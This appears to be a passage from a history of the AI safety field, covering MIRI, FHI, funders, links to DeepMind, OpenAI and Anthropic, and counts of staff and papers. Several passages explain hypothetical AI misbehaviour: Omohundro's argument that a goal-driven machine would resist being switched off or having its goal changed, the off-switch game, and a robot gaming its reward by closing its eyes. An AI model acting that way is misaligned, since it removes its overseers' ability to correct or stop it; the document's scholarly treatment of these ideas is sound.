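| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 |

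Most of the jump in 2021 came from cryptocurrency. An anonymous donor gave about $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave about $4.4 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* reports 4,488 donors since the institute was founded, but ten individuals and organisations have each given at least $500,000.

### Four mission statements

The Singularity Institute was slow to change its official purpose after Yudkowsky changed his mind. In April 2004, about a year after he concluded that his first plan might have killed everyone, *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) still quoted the institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". By August 2005, the institute's notice offering signed books to donors, *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*, called the institute a think tank for "beneficial artificial intelligence". The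 stated purpose in its tax returns changed in the same way, but later.

| Years | Opening of the stated purpose | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Adds support for a research community |
| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Puts theory first and adds humanity's survival |
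| 2013–2015 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" | No longer assumes that the institute will build the AI |

The institute acted on the second statement. In 2007 it made the AI researcher Ben Goertzel its director of research, and the next year it helped pay for OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. Goertzel left the post in 2010 and published an essay attacking what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI without a proof of its safety would almost certainly destroy humanity. He said he had never seen a convincing argument for this. He had a point about the certainty, since the orthogonality thesis shows only that a powerful AI might have bad goals, not how likely an ordinary developer is to produce one.

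In a plan from 2011, the Singularity Institute had already put solving open problems in Friendly AI theory among its main tasks. Muehlhauser completed this change of aim, though even in 2013 the institute kept the option of building a superintelligence itself "as necessary". In December 2012 he sold the institute's annual conference and the name "Singularity" to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The institute announced its present name on 30 January 2013, though Burden et al. date the renaming to 2012. On his website, Yudkowsky writes that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning in 2000 and has since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations".

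### From mathematics to a campaign for a halt

In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Its best-known result is *Logical Induction* (2016), which shows how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. This matters for alignment because an AI that redesigns itself has to judge programs too complicated to check completely. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million more, partly because an outside expert had praised the paper.

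In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default, which made the work hard for donors to evaluate. In December 2020 it reported slow progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017 and said it needed to change course. Meanwhile, other laboratories were using neural networks to build much more capable AI, and MIRI's mathematics did not yet help anyone control these systems.

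In 2000, Yudkowsky advised his supporters to evade any rules on AI. He expected a superintelligence to be good by default, so he thought delay would mean more deaths. He later came to expect that it would be lethal by default, and in March 2023 he therefore called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

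Malo Bourgon became chief executive that spring, and on 4 January 2024 he announced the new strategy. Timelines dates the announcement ten days later and describes it as a move towards theory, but both claims are wrong. Bourgon put policy first, public communication second and research third. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. A new team began to study how governments could write and enforce such limits. In June, the group working on the mathematical theory of agents left to continue independently.

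This is still MIRI's position in late 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The title's claim applies to superintelligence built with present methods, and they do not argue that safe superintelligence is impossible in principle. Critics can accept that current methods are inadequate and still doubt that failure is nearly certain, much as Goertzel did in 2010.

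Under the four-part test, MIRI's main activity today is closer to the imaginary league that campaigns to outlaw thinking machines than to the three researchers in a rented office. A halt would not make any AI safe through its goals or design, although it might give researchers time to do so. MIRI still does some technical research, and the opening words of its stated purpose have not changed since 2013, but a body founded in 2024 with the same priorities would have a weak claim to meet criterion (d). MIRI's claim to have been first therefore rests on its early work.

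MIRI is paying for the campaign largely from savings. Its *Form 990* (2025) shows net assets of $15.2 million at the end of 2024. MIRI expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025, and at that rate the money would last little more than two years without new gifts.

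## How people, money and ideas passed to later organisations

Many alignment researchers now work at laboratories such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These laboratories are far larger than the Singularity Institute ever was, and none of them began as part of it. The institute's claim to have been first would matter little if they had arisen without it. Speaker lists, grant records and letters document several links between the institute and the laboratories, as well as AI safety research that began elsewhere.

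### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. In the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, FHI researcher Sandberg (2024) finds it surprising that the institute ever started. Academic funders prefer work with high prestige, a track record and a clear discipline, and FHI had none of these. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom found one patron. James Martin, a writer on computing, gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 through the Oxford school named after him.

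FHI would at first have failed criterion (c), because AI was only one of its interests. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Dewey had been a research associate of the Singularity Institute.

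Bostrom's argument drew on a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro asked what a machine that was good at planning would do, given almost any goal. A robot that only wants to win at chess, like the paperclip machine, has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. It also has a reason to acquire money and faster computers, because they would help it win. If its owner offers to make it love checkers instead, it will refuse, because it judges the offer by its present goal and would win less chess. Omohundro gave an argument for expecting such behaviour, which Thomas Ryan had described in a 1977 novel.

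The argument applies only to a machine that considers everything it could do in the world. An ordinary chess program evaluates moves on a board and doesn't take its power supply into account. Bostrom's case therefore depended on a machine with very broad abilities. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* summarises his argument that machines might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it, and that an extremely powerful one with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis story that Yudkowsky had discussed in 2001. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, credits a version of it to Minsky.

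The book succeeded where the institute had not, though its message was much the same. According to Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell thought it "more clearly and carefully stated" than MIRI's arguments. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention. It probably also helped that the book came from an Oxford professor, since Frickel and Gross's theory would predict that the same ideas spread further with academic standing behind them.

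FHI grew to about 40 people and helped to start other bodies. Its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in 2012. In 2020 FHI's host faculty froze its hiring and fundraising, which pushed researchers into other organisations. FHI's governance group left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Much of a £13.3 million grant remained unspent, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, an FHI insider, blames university bureaucracy. One administrator said it took reading and writing 308 emails to get at one small grant.

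### LessWrong and the Singularity Summits

FHI was also involved in starting *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about human reasoning, in November 2006. Its main writers were Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky posted almost daily on how people fool themselves and how they might do better, and in 2009 his posts became the founding material of LessWrong, a public forum. Many readers came for the advice on reasoning and encountered the arguments about AI later. Muehlhauser wrote for LessWrong before joining the institute as an intern in 2011, and he was running the institute within the year.

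The institute met more established people through its Singularity Summits, which Yudkowsky, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started at Stanford in 2006 and which ran every year until 2012. The speakers disagreed widely about AI, and people could attend without supporting the institute. Karnofsky planned to go in 2010 even though he did not think donors should give to the institute. He wrote that the risks deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off (GiveWell, 2010). The next year Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told Karnofsky that he valued the Summit as a place to spread ideas about AI safety (GiveWell, 2011).

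| Person | Early contact | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Spoke at the 2010 Summit | Co-founder of DeepMind |
| Jaan Tallinn | Gave to the institute, spoke at the 2011 Summit | Co-founder of two research bodies, investor in DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Max Tegmark | Spoke at the 2011 Summit | Co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| Daniel Dewey | Research associate of the institute | Researcher at FHI, then adviser to Open Philanthropy |
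| Chris Olah | Spoke at the 2012 Summit | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Worked on logic with MIRI from 2012 | Safety researcher at OpenAI, founder of the Alignment Research Center |
| Dario Amodei | Discussed strategy with MIRI in 2013 | Co-founder of Anthropic |

A talk or meeting does not prove that anyone changed course because of it. Legg, for instance, had already worked for Goertzel's AI company around 2000 and written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he spoke at the Summit. MIRI's contact with Christiano was closer. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that he was still developing a piece of mathematics that came out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

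### How DeepMind found an investor

The Summits' most important result was probably Thiel's investment in DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, founded the company in London in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build a general AI, which few investors would consider. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and spent a year preparing to meet him. According to Business Insider, following a New York Times report, Hassabis approached Thiel at a party in Thiel's home and talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but very different strengths. Thiel invited the three founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

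According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, the two men instead met at the conference. The accounts are consistent if they met at the party Thiel gave for the Summit's speakers, who in 2010 included Hassabis and Legg. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Yudkowsky helped connect DeepMind with Thiel and had inspired one of the company's founders.

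Tallinn said his fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. His comment, preserved in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, corrected the claim in some accounts that he funded DeepMind from the start. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to news reports.

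DeepMind's founders also knew Bostrom's circle. In January 2011 Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference, where participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*.

### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky published the most thorough criticism the Singularity Institute had received. He posted it on LessWrong, where supporters would see it, and raised three objections to the institute's case.

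His first objection was that a Friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if the institute had an apparently watertight argument for its design and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He noted that cryptographers still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice.

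He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool, such as Google Maps. A tool and an agent both work out which action would best serve some purpose, but a tool shows the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. Nothing in the design of Google Maps would lead it to trick a driver who rejects its route. A very capable tool could help people solve the problem of Friendliness, and they could test each answer before relying on it.

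Finally, he doubted that the future would resemble the institute's scenario at all. He thought specialised AI might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory of Friendliness would be useless by then. He thought there was also a more than 90 percent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant.

Karnofsky was equally critical of the organisation. He said that it had few impressive endorsements, that it avoided tests of its own competence, and that its supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational, with few achievements to support that belief. The 2009 theft came to 22 percent of that year's budget. Some supporters replied that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected that argument and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar did too.

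Yudkowsky's reply was mainly about tools. He argued that a tool has to choose what to tell its user, and that this choice can do harm by itself. In an example he borrowed from a LessWrong reader, a sick man asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program only displays a sentence saying that he will certainly die soon, but he believes it and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky added that a plan clever enough to be worth having might be too complicated for anyone to check, and that tools would need the same specialists as agents would.

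He was right that showing a program's output on a screen does not make the program safe, but as Karnofsky argued, people who see a plan before it takes effect at least have a chance to reject it. In practice, the weakness of tools may be that their owners go on to give them the power to act. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described how he routinely writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same with chatbots.

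The institute largely accepted the complaints about it as an organisation. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, said they were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers after taking over, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

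### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's most influential argument in 2012 was that computer scientists would be the experts on the danger if it were real, so their lack of interest suggested that they had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he heard more about such researchers. Most of them were not interested in the subject or feared that discussing it would make them look unserious, but they did not necessarily have definite reasons for dismissing it. Fredkin had encountered the same fear of looking unserious in the 1970s.

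The reaction to *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind further. The critics he read did not persuade him, and none used his distinction between tools and agents. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed with Bostrom that there was a problem. Karnofsky also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and saw that it might make an agent easier to build than a tool. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had expertise on these risks, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

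His account, which Open Philanthropy released in 2016, shows that the absence of experts had itself discouraged funding, and how a determined outsider could reason carefully and still be wrong about the field for years. He did not withdraw all his earlier views, though. He credited MIRI with fixing some of its organisational faults, and he still thought tools might have some potential.

### Money from Tallinn, Musk and Open Philanthropy

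Before 2015 the field had very little funding. Open Philanthropy estimated that MIRI and FHI each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Tallinn was a major donor to MIRI. He also helped to found the Cambridge centre, and in 2014 he started the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Tegmark and three others.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people from the older safety groups together in Puerto Rico. Many of them signed an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, which was worded broadly enough that people who weren't worried about superintelligence could sign it. Days later Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, five times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and FHI. In August 2014 he had recommended *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to his donation.

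The Future of Life Institute distributed the money through an open competition, awarding about $7 million that July to 37 projects, most of them at universities. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, but computer scientists with no connection to Yudkowsky or Bostrom could now get grants too. A student in 1975 could not have made a career of working on safe superintelligence, and the grants partly removed that obstacle.

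Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, had far more money to give, mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2015 it commissioned Dewey, by then at FHI, to survey the field. The following year, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority and a larger bet than the organisation's other causes.

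Open Philanthropy's grant of $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. The funder disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and that her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Daniela Amodei later became president of Anthropic. When 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy funds, interviewed Karnofsky, it mentioned the conflict of interest. Because of such ties, approval from several organisations in this circle should not be treated as several independent opinions, though the ties do not show that a grant was wrong.

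### Work that began elsewhere

AI researchers had meanwhile taken up the question themselves. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the main American association for AI research (AAAI), appointed a panel on the field's long-term future. The panel of about two dozen researchers included Etzioni, who had tried to program the First Law in 1994, and Margaret Boden. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on precautions for spliced DNA.

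In its interim report, the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of machines on a large scale, but it called for research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Like the ten men at Bellagio, the panel disbanded, so it fails criterion (a). It was also not wholly independent of the earlier warnings, since Horvitz told The New York Times that AI scientists had to respond to the growing number of people who were worried. In 2014 he and his wife endowed a study at Stanford that will report on AI every few years for a century, but it covers all of AI's effects on society.

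Russell has a better claim to have come to the subject independently. He and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, by asking what would happen if AI succeeded. In 1998 he proposed that a program could infer someone's goals from their behaviour, an approach now known as inverse reinforcement learning. He was interested in how people and animals move, and only later saw that a machine might learn human values this way. He also knew the other tradition. The textbook's 2009 edition discussed Friendly AI, and in 2013 he gave the keynote address at a conference that FHI hosted.

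In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. His group's paper *The Off-Switch Game* analysed a robot that is unsure what a person wants. Suppose an action is worth *u* to the person. The robot can act, which is worth the average of *u*; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the person switch it off. A person who knows what they want will allow the action only when *u* is positive, so the third choice is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), which is never less than either of the others.

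Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 − 4). Letting the person decide is worth 6, because the person stops the action if it is bad. The robot therefore has its own reason to leave the switch alone. That reason is weaker if the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly 40 percent of the time, deferring is worth only 2, the same as acting at once. The reason also disappears if the robot becomes certain of *u*.

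*Creating Friendly AI* had used the same idea of a machine that treats its goal as a guess. But Russell's group stated its assumptions mathematically, so other people could find out exactly where the result fails.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also from 2016, did most to give machine-learning researchers something to work on. Its six authors, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, used the example of a cleaning robot:

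- It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may close its eyes.
- It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from limited supervision.
- It should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

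Some of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were old. The vase that a robot knocks over resembles Weld and Etzioni's steamroller on the highway, and the robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes resembles McCarthy's machine with the reward button. But by 2016 researchers had learning programs that made such mistakes in simple games, so they could run experiments. Readers also didn't have to believe in superintelligence to accept the paper's concerns.

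"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has links to the pioneers, although it can look like a fresh start by mainstream researchers. Four of its six authors had earlier contact with them: Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt had joined Amodei and Karnofsky in the 2013 discussion with MIRI. The four restated the older concerns as problems that a machine-learning conference would accept.

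### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founding statement, of December 2015, described a nonprofit that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money. In May of that year, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had given a more specific motive in a private email to Musk. He wrote that people almost certainly could not stop AI from being developed, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Because Altman wrote it before the founding, it is better evidence of the motive than anyone's recollection.

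Musk has since told a more personal story, in which he fell out with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, over whether it mattered if machines replaced people. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens its history of the AI race at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Page was a guest. The quarrel may well have strengthened Musk's resolve, but Altman had already proposed the project to him two months before the party.

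Altman's link to the pioneers is clear. In a February 2015 blog post, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended *Superintelligence*. He thanked Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, for reading drafts.

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left at the end of 2020. OpenAI announced that he and several colleagues planned a project that would focus less on products and more on research. They founded Anthropic, which said in May 2021 that it would make AI systems more reliable and easier to steer and interpret. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. The following year's round was much bigger. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, people from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led it a few months before FTX collapsed.

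Amodei's later explanations differ a little in emphasis. He has said that his group believed larger models would keep improving, but that size alone would not make them safe. He has also denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the main reason, and said it is better to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to argue with someone else's. Journalists have described quarrels over Altman's leadership and control of the research. These motives are compatible, and the founders' early statements mentioned only the more flattering ones.

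### Whether the pioneers sped up AI

The pioneers' warnings may have brought the danger closer if they inspired people to found DeepMind and OpenAI. Altman, who helped found OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the record supports much of what he said.

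Thiel supported both the institute and DeepMind. In 2012 Karnofsky had already observed that Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which conflicted with the institute's views, so the pioneers should perhaps have foreseen a split. Thiel's and Yudkowsky's aims have since diverged completely. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports a 2025 lecture in which Thiel said that the Antichrist of our century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Yudkowsky has written that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances because it destroyed a growing spirit of cooperation.

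One reply is that others would have built the same machines. Much of the progress came from faster chips and from research on neural networks by people such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had no link to the institute. Google had its own deep-learning group by 2011. Hassabis also had his own reasons for pursuing AI. According to *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, he thinks of himself as a pure scientist who wants to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did. AI would therefore probably have come eventually without the pioneers, but they could still have brought it forward by some years.

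Another reply is that the new laboratories started with people who cared about safety. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Legg and Amodei, showed how to train a program on human judgments. People compared pairs of short video clips, a second program learned to predict their choices, and the first program learned to do what the second predicted people would prefer. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in writing. Wiener would have recognised this as progress on his problem. Yet OpenAI later used the same method to make ChatGPT helpful enough to sell, which sped up the competition.

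Whether the pioneers did more good than harm depends on the balance between the two effects. Suppose they brought dangerous AI forward by five years but started alignment research ten years early. If that research advances steadily, the world is five years better prepared. If most of it can't be done until there are capable machines to experiment on, the early start helps much less and the pioneers may have done net harm. MIRI's slow progress in mathematics suggests that part of the early start was wasted. But supporting the objection still requires an estimate of how much sooner the laboratories arrived, and nobody has a good one.

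### Whether transhumanism skewed the field

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted both eugenics and transhumanism. The movements, whose initials form the acronym, include transhumanism, Extropianism, the LessWrong community's rationalism, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Gebru and Torres cite a racist message that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023.

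They argue that these movements drive the race to build general AI, and that talk of extinction or utopia distracts from harm that AI companies already do, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. They also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list the conditions under which it should work. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead.

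Whether the danger is real does not depend on the history of the idea. Turing, Wiener and Good gave their warnings before an organised transhumanist movement existed, and Wiener's argument about badly chosen purposes does not depend on any hope of becoming more than human. Russell reached similar conclusions largely through his own research. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the field's separation from transhumanism to 2013 and after. The bundle also groups people who now want opposite things, such as those racing to build general AI and those who, like Yudkowsky, want governments to stop them.

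The objection is stronger as a claim about priorities. People who count the trillions who might live in a transhuman future will give far more weight to extinction than to any present injustice. Open Philanthropy noted in its early review that MIRI and FHI had not focused much on the use of AI for war, surveillance and social control, although those risks seemed potentially as important as losing control of the machines. Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy while working at a laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, thought that AI's effect on the military balance between nations might be among the most serious and least studied dangers. Wiener, Michie's group and CPSR had all worried about such uses decades earlier.

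The engineering argument also has a respectable precedent outside the movements that Gebru and Torres attack, since Leveson would have insisted on a list of hazards before anyone switched the system on. People inside those movements have supported it too. Drexler's services and Karnofsky's tools are both systems with a defined job, and Yudkowsky came to want the first powerful AI to have a defined job as well.

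## How fast the field grew and how much of it traces to the pioneers

Until March 2004, Yudkowsky was the Singularity Institute's only full-time employee. By 2025, about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post. Even if the institute came first, it may have had little influence on most of them. Counts of organisations, staff and papers give some idea of how much of the growth came from the pioneers, meaning Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the people and organisations around them.

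### Counting organisations and staff

The post's first version listed 70 technical organisations, starting with MIRI in 2000, and estimated that they had 645 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time researchers count as one. A second list had 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy, with 489 FTEs. The technical list included Apart Research twice. After corrections, the totals were 629 technical FTEs, 604 of them at organisations still doing technical work, and 500 FTEs at 49 non-technical organisations.

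The author found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The final figure for each was "an intuitive guess".

Readers soon pointed out that some counts were too low and others too high. The technical list had 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40. The list had 10 at Russell's centre in Berkeley, where a researcher counted about 18 technical staff. Many Chinese groups were missing, as were academics who study AI safety outside safety organisations. The non-technical list included 25 FTEs for a Cambridge centre, although someone who works there guessed that only a quarter of its work was relevant.

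The omissions probably outweigh the exaggerations, because a great many university researchers write about safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 authors whose relevant papers were all about safety, of whom only 1,233 had written two or more. Most of the others presumably worked on one project and moved on, so they would add much less to a count of full-time staff than their number suggests.

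There seems to be no comparable staff count for 2026. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Between 2,000 and 2,500 potential recruits were expected to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's whole staff in the 2025 count.

### Why the growth rates differ

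The post's author fitted a curve to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21 percent a year, which doubles the number in about 3.6 years. But in 2022 the same author had estimated that the whole field had 400 people. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40 percent a year, which doubles the number in about two years.

| Staff | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate | Growth per year |
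|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Both | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The figures differ partly because the 21 percent covers only technical staff, and the number of non-technical staff seems to have grown much faster. The figure of 71 percent is still hard to believe, although governments did found several large bodies in these years, including the European AI Office, which has 50 FTEs on the list. On the first 2025 list, non-technical organisations founded before 2023 have 294 FTEs. Either they nearly tripled their staff in three years, or the 2022 estimate left many people out. The author included more organisations in 2025, so the second explanation is at least partly right.

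The other part of the difference comes from the author's assumption that each organisation has had its present staff since the year it was founded. The curve therefore starts with 50 safety researchers at MIRI, FHI and DeepMind in 2010, 30 of them at DeepMind, which was founded that year and can hardly have employed that many. Growth from 50 to 604 in 15 years averages 18 percent a year, or 26 percent if DeepMind's 30 are left out of the first year. A reader who remembered 2015 estimated that at most 30 people were then working on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in the model, and the author accepted the criticism.

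Growth of about 25 percent a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for technical staff. On the corrected list, more than three quarters of the technical staff in 2025 worked at organisations founded in 2021 or later. The two oldest organisations had no technical staff on it, because FHI had closed and MIRI had turned to policy. MIRI is on the non-technical list, with 5 FTEs.

### Safety papers at three conferences

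Counts of papers avoid some of these problems because conferences publish complete records. In 2026 a research team used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2 percent) as AI safety.

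| Conference year | Papers on AI safety | Papers on all subjects | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, as the conferences grew more than fourfold and safety's share of accepted papers grew about 25-fold. The number of safety papers almost doubled each year on average, far faster than staff numbers grew on any plausible estimate. Either safety researchers became much more productive, or people outside the safety organisations wrote most of the new papers.

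The 25-fold increase is uncertain because it starts from only nine papers. If the model missed another nine in 2019, the increase in share was only about 12-fold. Authors may also have begun to describe familiar work as safety research once the subject became respectable, and the model classified the papers using only those descriptions. The team published the model's reasoning for each paper and conceded that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy.

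The conference records also cover only part of the field's output, because they leave out preprints, workshop papers, blog posts and rejected submissions. For instance, the team found only nine papers on AI control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to, although the 2025 list includes whole organisations that work on this.

A broader definition gives a much larger field that grew more slowly. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a machine-learning model to find anything "in the ballpark" of AI safety, including security, and estimated that researchers released about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023. The annual number roughly quadrupled over that period, growing about 33 percent a year. These articles made up only about 2 percent of all AI research. Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford produced the most, and the pioneers founded none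 of them.

### How many papers have a link to the pioneers

If the pioneers' organisations had produced most of the growth, their share of safety papers should have stayed high. The team that classified the conference papers also collected data that can test this. It searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then used a language model to check whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.

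An organisation or funder on the team's list supported five of the nine safety papers in 2019 and 150 of 954, or 16 percent, in 2026. The 2026 figures exclude 45 papers that the team could not retrieve. Supported papers increased thirtyfold, but papers without such support rose from 4 to 804, accounting for about 85 percent of the total increase.

The small number of papers in 2019 also matters here, but probably does not change the conclusion. If the model had missed nine more papers that year, all by outsiders, the linked share would have been 28 percent, still well above the 2026 figure of 16 percent. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 percent.

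The test overstates the pioneers' influence in one respect, because the team's list includes large laboratories with many other origins. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the papers, more than any other laboratory's. DeepMind found an early investor through the Singularity Institute, but that is weak grounds for crediting the institute with everything DeepMind has published since. The list also includes Mila, a deep-learning institute in Montreal.

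Funding is a narrower measure of the pioneers' influence. Open Philanthropy, which made AI a priority after *Superintelligence* and long discussions with MIRI, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about 5 percent of the total. The next most common charitable funder appears in ten.

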